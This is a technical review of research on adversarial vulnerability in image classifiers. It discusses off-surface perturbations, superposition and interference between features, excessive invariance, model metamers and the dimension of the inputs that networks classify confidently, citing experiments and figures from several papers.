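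Adversarial attacks work almost as well when restricted to perturbations that move images off the surface where the training data lies. Perturbations that stay on the surface must be several times as large, but they make more sense to a viewer. For example, one shortened an airplane's wings and coloured it like a bird.

However, the comparison with random vectors weakens the case for the model. The surface has only about 2% to 4% as many dimensions as the input space, so nearly any perturbation lies mostly off it. The attacks were only slightly more perpendicular to the surface than a random vector on CIFAR-10, and less so on the other two collections. Even for a linear classifier with random weights, a perturbation would have to be about five times as large if it were confined to a random 128-dimensional subspace of CIFAR-10's space. The measurements show that networks react to directions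 off the estimated surface, but not that they are especially sensitive to them.

The estimated surface is also too coarse. The average CIFAR-10 image was 7.88 away from its reconstruction in ℓ2 distance, while the average successful attack moved an image only about 0.30. The reconstruction error that Shamir and colleagues report elsewhere implies a distance of about 0.55, still larger than the attack. Much of what the autoencoder discards is real variation between photographs. A feature that predicts the class must vary across natural images, so it cannot lie in a direction those images never occupy. This conflicts with Shamir and colleagues' suggestion that off-surface directions correspond to non-robust features. They also leave open why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

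Salvatore and colleagues studied the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class, and found that it has orders of magnitude more dimensions than natural human concepts do. They argue that, since volume grows exponentially with dimension, networks must assign to a class exponentially many inputs that people would not. This is good evidence that networks don't confine a class to the region its images occupy. But a high dimension isn't by itself evidence of sensitivity. A linear classifier that is invariant in all but one direction assigns each class half of the entire space, and that half has the full number of dimensions.

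### More data helps on the surface, but not off it

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built a dataset whose surface they knew exactly, so they didn't have to estimate it. A program randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. For almost every ordinary adversarial example, the nearest point on the surface was the original image, so the perturbation had left the surface at nearly a right angle. This result alone is unsurprising, since the transformations of a letter have only six dimensions in a 784-dimensional space.

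Stutz and colleagues then searched for adversarial examples on the surface by adjusting the transformation instead of the pixels. These examples exist but were harder to find. A network might recognise a letter at one angle and misread it at another, although both images are valid examples of the letter. Such a network is not invariant to a change that occurs in the data and carries no class information.

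Stutz and colleagues varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. With more images, test error fell, and so did the success rate of attacks that stayed on the surface. The success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed unless the network also received adversarial training. The pattern was similar on handwritten letters and digits but weaker on pictures of clothing, where they had to estimate the surface and some of the on-surface images were unrealistic. These results fit the distinction between occupied and empty directions, because additional images cover more of the surface but provide no information about the space around it.

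Their networks were convolutional and used weight decay, so this combination doesn't reliably remove sensitivity to directions off the surface. If the conjecture about weight sharing is right, weight sharing may even cause some of that sensitivity. The background pixels near the edge of a handwritten letter are always black, but the filters that scan them have learned to respond to strokes elsewhere in the image. Blurring, by contrast, removes fine detail from every position at once.

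### Fragile networks without empty directions

Training can also produce a fragile network by using directions that the data do occupy. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) studies two-layer ReLU networks trained on nearly orthogonal examples. A robust network exists for such data, with a separate unit for each example that is active only on that example. Changing one of this network's answers takes a perturbation proportional in size to √d, where d is the input dimension. The length of the inputs is also proportional to √d.

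Training doesn't find this network. Vardi and colleagues analysed gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. Once gradient flow has classified every example correctly, it tends towards a network that satisfies the conditions for minimising the size of the parameters while giving every example a score of at least 1. They proved that every such network is fragile, whatever its width. With m training examples and classes of similar size, the perturbation needed to change a classification has a size proportional to √(d/m), and its direction is the sum of the training examples, each multiplied by its label (+1 or −1).

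This direction lies within the span of the training data. If the classes are equally large, it is the difference between their averages, and it is discriminative if the classes really have different averages. The theorem covers at most 1,024 training examples for inputs with 3,072 values, but in experiments the same perturbation also changed almost all labels in much larger datasets.

An implicit bias is a preference for certain solutions that comes from the training method and the network design, not from the data. Frei and colleagues proved in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) that, for data in well-separated clusters, the implicit bias of gradient flow favors two-layer ReLU networks that classify new data well but are not robust, even though robust networks exist.

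Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, traced the problem to ReLU units' tendency to learn the average direction of a whole class. In their model, the two classes are made up of K clusters, whose centres have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another. With 100 clusters, an attacker can shift an input by 0.01 along each centre and change the score by a total of 1, enough to cancel the input's original score. The whole perturbation has a length of only 0.1.

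Min and Vidal replaced the ReLU with a version that raises its output to a power, such as 3. Cubing reduces the contribution of each 0.01 shift to about a millionth, and units tend to learn individual cluster centres. The resulting classifier withstands perturbations of up to about 0.71, regardless of the number of clusters. They proved these limits for two classifiers that they wrote down explicitly. Their claim that training produces these classifiers is partly a conjecture, which their experiments support.

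Changing the training method may help too. Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, trained a network one layer at a time, with a penalty that keeps images of the same class close together and those of different classes apart. On MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10 images, its accuracy under attack fell more slowly than that of a conventionally trained network. But the main comparison used a single-step attack, which often misses weaknesses that stronger attacks reveal.

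Even a bias towards robust solutions may have little effect in practice. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied a network with two units and two training examples, at −1 and +1 on a line. Training moves the boundary towards the midpoint, which is the most robust position. But for almost all starting weights, its distance from the midpoint shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(t), where t is the number of steps. At that rate, the distance left after a thousand steps is halved only after about a million steps.

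## Interference between features that share dimensions

A network may also react to irrelevant changes because its layers have too few dimensions to represent every property of an image separately. Each layer turns an image into a list of numbers called activations, and many researchers assume that it represents each property, such as "striped" or "has wheels", as a direction in the space of possible activations. They call such a property a feature, whether or not it predicts the class. A layer with 512 activations can have at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, so if it represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

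Suppose that feature i has the direction vᵢ, of length 1, and is present in an image with strength aᵢ. The layer's activations are then the sum h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, and a later layer can read feature j by multiplying h by vⱼ. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the reading as

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + sum over i ≠ j of aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ).

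The first term is the feature's own activation. The second is interference, the sum of every other feature's activation, each weighted by the overlap vᵢ·vⱼ between that feature's direction and this one's. The overlap is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones.

Suppose that 100 features unrelated to cats, such as brickwork and handwriting, each overlap the "cat" feature by 0.05. If an ordinary image contains one of them at strength 1, the "cat" reading rises by 0.05. A network can suppress this by subtracting 0.08 from the reading and setting negative results to zero. But an attacker who nudges all 100 features by 0.02 adds

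100 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1

to the reading, which is enough to pass the threshold. The nudges have a total ℓ2 size of √100 × 0.02 = 0.2. A change of 0.2 to just one of these features would raise the reading by 0.01, a tenth as much.

None of the 100 features predicts the class, so a classifier should ignore them, yet moving an image along them raises its "cat" score. If real perturbations work this way, they move images along non-discriminative directions, as step 2 of the argument against invariance claims, and the argument's conclusion is true. The overlap persists through training because few features are active at once in ordinary images. The interference therefore does little harm on average, and the benefit of representing more features can outweigh it.

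The attacker can do better by changing the "cat" feature as well. The most efficient change of size 0.2 raises the reading by 0.22, and 80% of that comes from the "cat" feature itself. Interference matters more in crowded layers. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound of d(d − m)/m on the sum of squared overlaps over all ordered pairs of d unit-length directions in m dimensions. If the overlaps are spread evenly, the best attack on a feature is therefore at least √(d/m) times as effective as changing that feature alone. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, this factor is 2.2, and interference supplies at least four fifths of the effect. This arithmetic assumes the attacker can set each feature directly, but a real attacker changes pixels, and the earlier layers determine which features a small change can reach.

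### Toy networks that reconstruct their input

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues proposed a link between adversarial examples and superposition, in which features share dimensions. They used a small network that compresses a list of features into fewer dimensions and then tries to reconstruct the list. They attacked the network with perturbations a tenth the size of an average input. Shi and colleagues report that the network's vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed.

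Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended the experiment. Their networks have 100 input features and 20 hidden dimensions, and compute

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where column i of W is the direction of feature i and b is a list of adjustable constants. The experimenter decides how often each feature is present, and the rarer the features are, the more of them the network stores. Since a stored feature's direction has a length of about 1, adding up the squared weights gives a rough count of the stored features. Dividing by the number of dimensions gives the features per dimension.

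Across 30 networks, vulnerability rose with superposition, with a correlation of about 0.99 under attacks of the kind Elhage and colleagues had used. But vulnerability dipped when the features formed opposite pairs. A likely reason is that each feature in such a pair can only lower the other's reading, and the ReLU sets negative readings to zero. Vulnerability therefore depends on the sign and arrangement of the overlap as well as its amount.

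Gorton and Lewis then trained the networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. For features of the same rarity, adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In one pair of networks they examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the robust one. They conclude that superposition and robustness control each other in these models.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, studied this question in the same kind of network. Adversarially trained networks gave more features a vector of almost zero length than ordinary networks did, which effectively drops those features. This happened at all four levels of feature rarity tested, but Elimadi had chosen those levels because the difference appears there. Elimadi then built a dataset with 30 strong features, with values up to 6, and 70 weak ones, with values up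 to 0.2, and called the weak ones non-robust. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly those 70 every time, while the ordinary networks dropped none at two of the four levels. On this account, adversarial training discards non-robust features, and superposition falls because fewer features are left to store.

However, the attack is large enough to erase or fake a weak feature even without interference, when the feature's direction is at right angles to all the others. The attack's size is a tenth of the average input's, or roughly 0.9 to 1.4 for this dataset, which is several times the largest value of a weak feature. Adversarial training can therefore reduce superposition even where superposition didn't cause the vulnerability, which weakens one of Gorton and Lewis's two causal claims. These networks also have no classes, so an attack increases the reconstruction error but doesn't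 produce a wrong label, and calling a feature "non-robust" here can't imply that it predicts the class.

### A classification task with too few dimensions

In the classification task Stevinson and colleagues used, each input contains several numbers for each class, and the correct class is the one whose numbers have the largest sum. They could therefore recompute the correct class after every perturbation, and they counted an attack as successful only if the network's answer changed and the correct class didn't.

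Their network compresses the input into m dimensions with a matrix Wₑ, then reads the score of each of k classes along a direction w. For a fixed ℓ2 size, the perturbation that best raises the score of class t over that of class s is proportional to

Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s).

The attack changes the evidence for every class whose direction overlaps with w_t − w_s, including classes unrelated to s or t. Projected gradient descent found perturbations that closely matched the predicted direction. Their cosine similarity to it was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with about 0 for random directions and 1 for identical ones.

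This match is weaker evidence than it looks. Because the network is linear, the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores, so a gradient-based attack should match it whether or not the directions overlap. Shi and colleagues also note that the formula alone doesn't establish that superposition causes the vulnerability.

Removing the overlap is a better test. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any size tested. Robust accuracy fell steadily as the researchers added classes:

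| Size of the hidden layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The number of classes alone can't explain this, because robust accuracy was 11.1% with 8 classes in 2 dimensions but 87.2% with 10 classes in 5 dimensions. In another test, Stevinson and colleagues kept one class's direction at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then didn't change the evidence for that class.

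When a third class is much less likely than the leading classes, a small change in the evidence for it should make no difference, but a network with overlapping directions still responds to the change. Evidence for the third class isn't strictly non-discriminative in this task, since enough of it would make that class the correct answer.

### Why the same attack fools several networks

The best attack depends only on the overlaps between directions. Rotating all the directions in a network's hidden space together leaves these overlaps unchanged, so two networks whose directions differ only by a rotation have the same best attacks.

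The training data can push networks towards the same arrangement. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starts on three kinds of data. When the inputs were independent, the arrangements varied widely, and only 5% of attacks transferred from one network to another. When inputs from different classes were active in pairs, 33% transferred. When neighbouring classes in a ring tended to be active together, the data fixed the order of the directions, and 98% transferred.

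This explanation of transfer requires only that the same features tend to occur together in both networks' training data, which could be true even if the networks share no training images. The perturbation doesn't have to predict the target class.

It is less clear whether this interference explains why attacks transfer between image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues found that class directions overlapped in similar ways across networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. But when they took a network pretrained on millions of other photographs and fine-tuned it to nearly 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the class directions were about equally spaced and their order varied from run to run. If the arrangement of class directions determines how well attacks transfer, attacks should transfer poorly between these fine-tuned networks, which would be worth testing.

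### Vision transformers with a narrow layer

Stevinson and colleagues ran their main experiments on photographs with vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and repeatedly combine information from them. They inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they compared how much the perturbation shifted each class's score with the shift expected from the overlaps between class directions. They left out the original and target classes because those would have matched automatically.

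| Width of the layer (CIFAR-10, 10 classes) | Average overlap between class directions | Correlation between predicted and actual push | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack, limit 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation falls from 0.89 to 0.16 as the layer widens, which the theory predicts. Some of the fall probably has a simpler cause. In two dimensions, any shift that favours the target over the original class lies within 90 degrees of the predicted direction. With ten classes spread evenly around a circle, random shifts of this kind would have an average correlation of about 0.6 with the predicted direction.

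Accuracy under attack is more of a problem for the theory, because it barely changed when widening the layer removed four fifths of the overlap. Among correctly classified images, the share that survived the attack fell from 20% to 15%. Yet accuracy on images with ordinary corruptions, such as blur and noise, rose from 50.2% to 77.2% as the layer widened, so Stevinson and colleagues infer that vulnerability to attacks isn't just a symptom of limited capacity. That is reasonable, but the same figures also show that separating the class directions doesn't make a network robust. Features in earlier layers may still interfere, or the attacks may exploit something else.

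The researchers say their experiments show superposition to be sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary. They think an attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, and that superposition may be secondary in networks with plenty of capacity.

Overlap can also arise without a narrow layer. In a vision transformer with 384 activations, stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions that held 95% of the variation from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay can make a network less sensitive to directions the data never occupy, but it may also make the class directions overlap more.

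### Counting features in real networks

Class directions are easy to study because they are rows of the network's last weight matrix. Nobody has a list of the features in the earlier layers, so researchers estimate them with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a large dictionary of directions and rebuild each activation vector from a few of them.

Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, some of them adversarially. The more robust the network, the more accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct its activations from a fixed number of entries. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, because fewer features should be easier to capture, and say they can't think of another explanation.

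One alternative explanation is that robust networks ignore much of the fine detail in an image, so their activations may vary in fewer ways. Activations that varied along only ten perpendicular directions would be easy to rebuild from 16 entries, whether or not the network had adversarial training. Shi and colleagues also object that such confounding factors remain untested.

Gorton and Lewis also found that attacked images activated more dictionary entries than clean ones, as one would expect if attacks slightly change many features at once. In the last stage of the network, projected gradient descent raised the average number of active entries from 126 to 351, but the fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128. Unfamiliar images of any kind might also activate extra entries.

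Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, reject the measure based on squared weights for real networks, because rescaling the weights changes the result and the true features are unknown. When they applied it to the weights of sparse autoencoders, it gave values of 0.1 to 0.7 where the correct ones were between 1 and 4. Their own measure uses pᵢ, the share of all activation that goes to dictionary entry i, and defines the number of effective features as

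F = exp(−sum of pᵢ ln pᵢ).

F is 10 when ten entries are equally active and close to 1 when one entry dominates. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition.

By this measure, adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition. The number of effective features grew by up to 100% on two-class tasks and fell by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in the early layers and grew up to fourfold in the later ones. Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks add features to become robust when they have spare capacity and drop some when they don't. The decline that Gorton and Lewis report could fit this pattern, since ImageNet has a thousand classes.

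But F measures how evenly activity is spread over the dictionary, not how much the directions overlap. Autoencoders can also split one feature into several entries, which inflates the count. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend using F only to compare networks measured in the same way. Their results are evidence against the claim that robust networks generally have less superposition, but they don't show whether interference makes the other networks fragile.

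### A rival to non-robust features, or an account of their storage

Interference can be read as a rival explanation, in which perturbations look like noise because they nudge many unrelated features. On this reading, adversarial examples are evidence that networks aren't invariant to irrelevant directions. But networks trained on mislabelled adversarial images learn to classify ordinary photographs, and nudges to irrelevant features wouldn't teach them to do that. Gorton and Lewis reply that attacks encode interfering combinations of useful circuits, but in saying so they concede that the perturbations contain something predictive.

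On the other reading, superposition describes how networks store non-robust features. Photographs contain many weak patterns that predict the class, and a network of limited width can use more of them if their directions overlap. Elimadi's result fits this reading, although the weak features in that experiment had no class to predict. Stevinson and colleagues go further, arguing that the same feature could be robust in one network and non-robust in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with those that decide the class. Ilyas and colleagues, by contrast, define robustness using only the data and the permitted perturbations.

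The two mechanisms can occur separately. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, a linear classifier with a single score is fragile without superposition, because it adds up thousands of weak signals. In the toy task of Stevinson and colleagues, a network with enough dimensions resists every attack, while a narrower one fails because its directions overlap. In a network trained on photographs, a single perturbation could use both mechanisms, raising features that predict the target class while nudging others that don't. Step 2 would then be true of only one part of the perturbation.

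Measuring the two parts would require knowing the network's features. Researchers could instead keep the training data the same, reduce the overlap in every layer and test whether attacks become harder, but Gorton and Lewis know of no way to control superposition in real networks. Shi and colleagues consider it unresolved whether the vulnerability of deep networks in general comes from interference.

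## Excessive invariance: changes of class that a network ignores

A classifier that reacts to irrelevant changes in an image may also keep its answer when the image has changed to another class. Researchers call this second failure excessive invariance.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built a network F that gives as many output numbers as it receives input numbers and can run backwards, from any output to the one image that produces it. With C classes, the first C output numbers are the class scores, z_s. The remaining numbers, z_n, play no part in the classification. The group took the scores of one image, A, and the remaining numbers of another, B, and ran the network backwards:

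x′ = F⁻¹(z_s of A, z_n of B).

The network must give x′ exactly the same scores as A, but on both MNIST and ImageNet, x′ looked like B. The network was about as accurate as a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 30.4%. A standard ResNet-152 cannot run backwards, so the researchers instead adjusted an image's pixels until its scores closely matched those of an image from another class, and they got the same result.

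Some invariance of this kind is unavoidable, because a network that reduces an image to 1,000 scores has to give many images the same scores. The problem is that some images with the same scores show different things.

### Why training permits it

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct label. Once the scores put nearly all the probability on the correct label, the loss is close to zero, and using further evidence about the class would hardly reduce it. Jacobsen and colleagues express this with mutual information, I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

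I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s).

The left side is all the information the image x contains about its label y. Training increases the first term on the right, the information in the scores. The second term is what the other numbers, z_n, add once the scores are known, and it can be zero even if z_n alone identifies the class well. On MNIST, a classifier that used only z_n had an error rate of 0.34%, slightly lower than the 0.39% of the scores.

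In ordinary images, the two sets of numbers correspond to the same class. Combining numbers from different images produces a mismatch that never occurs in training.

The group then added a second classifier that predicts the class from z_n, and trained the network to make that classifier fail. The error rate for predicting the class from z_n rose to 27.70%, while the error rate for the scores stayed at 0.38%. Swapping z_n now changed a digit's style but usually not its class. However, z_n still contains a lot of class information, because a classifier can predict the class from it correctly 72% of the time.

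They also added a single pixel to each MNIST training image, in a position that revealed the class. A ResNet learned to classify these images without error, but its error rate was 73.80% on test images without the pixel. It had learned to ignore most of what makes a digit recognisable. The new loss reduced the error rate of the invertible network from 57.09% to 34.73%.

None of these changes has a size limit. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that, without a limit, any imperfect classifier trivially fails the test. If a classifier misreads some 3 as an 8, replacing an 8 with that 3 changes the class but not the classifier's answer. They therefore studied changes no larger than those that robust classifiers are supposed to withstand.

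### Two digits inside one radius

A 5-by-5-pixel image can show a "1" as a vertical line of five pixels in the fourth column, with stroke pixels set to 1 and background pixels set to 0. Adding three stroke pixels to the left of the line in the top row makes a "7". The ℓ2 distance between the two images is √3, or about 1.73.

If a classifier must be stable within a radius of 2 around the "1", it must classify the "7" as a "1". A radius of 1.7 excludes the "7", but it also excludes images that are still a "1". For example, moving the "1" one column to the left switches off five pixels and switches on five others, a distance of √10, or 3.16. Any radius large enough to include the moved "1" also includes the "7".

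Tramèr and colleagues make the argument in general terms. Let ε\*(x) be the size of the smallest change to an image x that gives it another valid class. A classifier whose prediction stays the same under all changes up to some size larger than ε\*(x) must miss at least one real change of class. If the prediction is stable only up to ε\*(x), larger changes that preserve the class may still alter it.

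If the "7" were also in the dataset, the mistake would lower the classifier's measured accuracy. Excessive invariance can therefore go unnoticed only if the dataset lacks such close pairs. Earlier work had found that images of different classes lie well apart in real datasets, but there may still be recognisable images in the space between them. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, and Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinite number of digits prepared this way might not include the altered ones they made.

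They also describe how training can reward the wrong feature. Suppose that the true class is the sign of x₁, which is always +0.5 or −0.5, and that x₂ is +1 or −1 and has the same sign as x₁ in 99% of the cleaned-up data. If an attacker can change each value by up to 0.99, a classifier that uses x₁ always fails. A classifier that uses x₂ keeps 99% robust accuracy, but its answer stays the same when a change of just over 0.5 in x₁ alters the true class. They call features like x₂ overly robust. A possible example is the number of bright pixels, which helps to identify an 8 in MNIST but is of little use for identifying digits in general.

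### The test with human labels

To change the class of an MNIST test digit with small edits, Tramèr and colleagues searched for a similar training digit from another class, allowing small shifts, rotations and changes of size. They then altered the test digit to look more like it. One version of the attack changed as few pixels as possible, about 26 on average when it succeeded. The other could change every pixel value by up to 0.3 or 0.4, so at the larger limit it could dim a stroke from 1 to 0.6 and brighten the background from 0 to 0.4.

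Forty people labelled the resulting images. The researchers counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new label. They then took the images that people most often relabelled and checked how often networks also gave them the new label.

| Change allowed | Attacks that changed people's label | Ordinary network gives the new label | Network trained at ℓ∞ limit 0.3 | Network trained at ℓ2 limit 2 |
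|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, by any amount | 55% | 80% | 56% | 27% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% | 5% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% | 19% |

Each attack produced only 100 images, but the adversarially trained networks did worse than the ordinary one in every comparison. When one of the researchers altered digits by hand, people gave a new label to 88% of those made at the 0.4 limit.

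The result also applies to certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof of stability. One such network had a guaranteed accuracy of at least 87% on MNIST for changes within a limit of 0.4. It gave the original label to 96% of the 100 automatically altered digits, but agreed with people on only 63% of them. On the handmade digits it agreed with people only 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network keeps the original label, which is wrong when the alteration has changed the digit.

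The geometric argument, that a network must ignore changes within the radius at which it is stable, explains only part of this. Networks trained at a limit of 0.2 also did worse than an ordinary network on changes of 0.3 and above, so their invariance extended further than the training required. Adding shifted and rotated digits to the training data made adversarially trained networks agree with people more often, but those trained at large limits still did worse than an ordinary network.

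In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen (2019) had already reported that robust classifiers were more vulnerable to such changes. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) later found the same pattern and tried to correct it by training on both kinds of altered digit.

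| Training | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Accuracy under attack, ℓ∞ limit 0.3 | Accuracy on handmade changes of class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Both kinds of altered digit together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both kinds gave a better balance but did not remove the conflict. It also depended on people labelling the new digits, because the algorithm that made them wrongly gave each one the label of the image it had started from. When Rauter and colleagues retrained the ordinary network on 500 of these digits with the algorithm's labels, its accuracy on ordinary digits fell to 7.9%.

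There is less evidence for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues pasted a pineapple over a goldfinch in an ImageNet picture, a change with an ℓ2 size of 19, and showed that random noise of the same size is imperceptible. They expected the conflict to appear in such datasets once networks became robust enough. In Bartoldson and colleagues' study, some CIFAR-10 images altered at the usual limit of 8/255 no longer looked like their original class to people, which suggests that the conflict has begun to appear.

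### Images that only the network recognises

A network may also treat an image as a typical member of a class when people see nothing in it. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started from white noise and adjusted it until the network's activations at a chosen layer nearly matched those for a natural image. The activations at every later layer then matched too, and the network gave both images the same label. They call the result a model metamer, after the term for physically different stimuli that look identical to people.

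People sorted these images into 16 categories. They recognised metamers from the early layers of ten vision networks, but their accuracy was close to chance on those from the last layers. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, so cross-entropy training with labels can't be the only cause. Networks that recognise spoken words also gave similar results.

Other networks also generally failed to recognise a standard network's late-layer metamers. If these invariances came from the task or the data, networks trained on the same photographs should share them. Feather and colleagues conclude that many of the invariances are specific to a single network.

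Adversarial training made the metamers much easier for people to recognise, though they were still harder to recognise than natural images. Training with random noise of the same size had no such effect. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), which used a different search method, also found that people recognised a robust network's invariant images more easily, and that some of the invariance remained specific to the network.

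This result is compatible with the MNIST results, where adversarial training made networks' labels match people's less often, because the two experiments test different things. Tramèr and colleagues made small changes that turned one digit into another and looked only at the network's final answer. Feather and colleagues matched a whole layer of activations and let the image differ from the original by any amount. Adversarial training can make a network ignore more of the small changes that alter an image's class, while removing some of its stranger invariances to larger changes.

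Greater robustness also doesn't reliably make metamers more recognisable. Across 26 vision networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.73, but most of it came from the gap between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, it was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two other networks were about equally robust, but people recognised metamers far more often from the one redesigned to sample images more carefully than from the one with a first stage modelled on the visual cortex.

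### How large is the set of confident answers?

Salvatore and colleagues measured the confident set, the set of all inputs to which a network gives a class a probability above 0.9. They sampled it by starting from uniform noise and changing the pixels to raise that probability until it passed 0.9.

They summarise the samples by their participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²),

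where the λs are the variances along the samples' principal directions. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction, and D if it is equal in all of them. For a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For natural images of a class, it was about 10. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images.

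Across 18 networks, the participation ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, to about 250 in the most robust. Nearly all samples looked like noise, and only a few classes in the most robust networks produced recognisable pictures. In one of these networks, the classes that did included deer, dogs and horses, which had participation ratios of 80 to 140.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that high dimension causes adversarial examples, because a set that fills most of the space is close to every image. In their toy model, the set is an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a D-dimensional cube. The expected squared distance from a random point to it is approximately

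(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Each coordinate of two random points differs by 1/6 on average, when squared. The ellipsoid has no extent in D − d directions, so the whole difference remains there, which gives the first term. In the other d directions, the ellipsoid's own size makes up some of the difference. With D = 3,072, the first term is 510 for d = 10, 470 for d = 250 and only 2 for d = 3,060.

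The second term is less accurate. For radii spread evenly between 6 and 30, Salvatore and colleagues report a squared distance of about 50 to a full-dimensional ellipsoid, but the formula gives about 11 because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, whereas attacks on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks typically need less than 1. The model shows that dimension can affect distance, but it doesn't reproduce the distances at which real networks fail.

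#### What starting from noise does to the estimate

A network's probabilities change continuously with its input, so any input above the threshold is surrounded by a small region of inputs that are also above it. Strictly speaking, the set of these inputs therefore has all 3,072 dimensions in every network, including the most robust. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples are spread, which depends on how the researchers obtained them.

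Uniform noise is spread evenly in all directions, so a million samples of it, the number used here, would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 without any network. For ordinary networks, the search reaches the threshold after a tiny step, so the samples are still almost the starting noise and their ratio has to be close to 3,063. A robust network requires a much larger step, which gives the search more room to change the noise. Part of the link between a low ratio and a large distance may therefore come from the sampling method.

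Salvatore and colleagues repeated the distance measurements for the class "truck", starting from natural images instead of noise. The distances were slightly smaller but closely tracked those from noise. This supports their use of noise to measure distance, but it doesn't check the dimension.

*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) provides better support. Fort and colleagues took random flat slices through training images and searched each slice for an input that the network would assign to another class. Slices with fewer than 72 dimensions were typically enough to raise the probability of that class to 50%. By this method, the set of inputs assigned to each CIFAR-10 class had more than 3,000 dimensions, so the high estimate doesn't depend on starting from noise. But these sets had higher dimension in networks that were more accurate or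 coped better with ordinary image corruptions. This doesn't contradict the later result, because resistance to corruptions differs from resistance to attacks, but it shows that a lower dimension isn't always a sign of a better network.

#### Does lower dimension cause robustness?

The correlation across 18 networks doesn't establish that a lower dimension makes a network more robust. Adversarial training might make a network less responsive to noise-like patterns, which would both improve its robustness and lower the measured dimension. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that new training methods could reduce the dimension, but they didn't reduce it by other means and test whether robustness improved.

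The fixed threshold also makes the comparison uneven. Robust networks typically assign a probability of only 60% to 70% to images they classify correctly, so a threshold of 90% excludes many natural images of the class, while for ordinary networks it includes most of them.

An attack only has to make a wrong class the most probable one, not reach 90% confidence. In the networks with the lowest dimension, the squared distance from noise to the confident set was about 600, an ℓ2 distance of roughly 24. Yet even the most robust of the 18 networks misclassifies about a quarter of test images under attacks with an ℓ2 size of at most 1.74. The distance to the confident set can therefore grow a lot while the decision boundary stays close to many images.

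### Both failures at the same distance

The MNIST network trained at a limit of 0.3 was too sensitive to changes in some directions and not sensitive enough in others when tested at a limit of 0.4. Ordinary attacks reduced its accuracy, measured with the original labels, to 7%. But when changes within the same limit made people see a different digit, the network gave the new label only 16% of the time.

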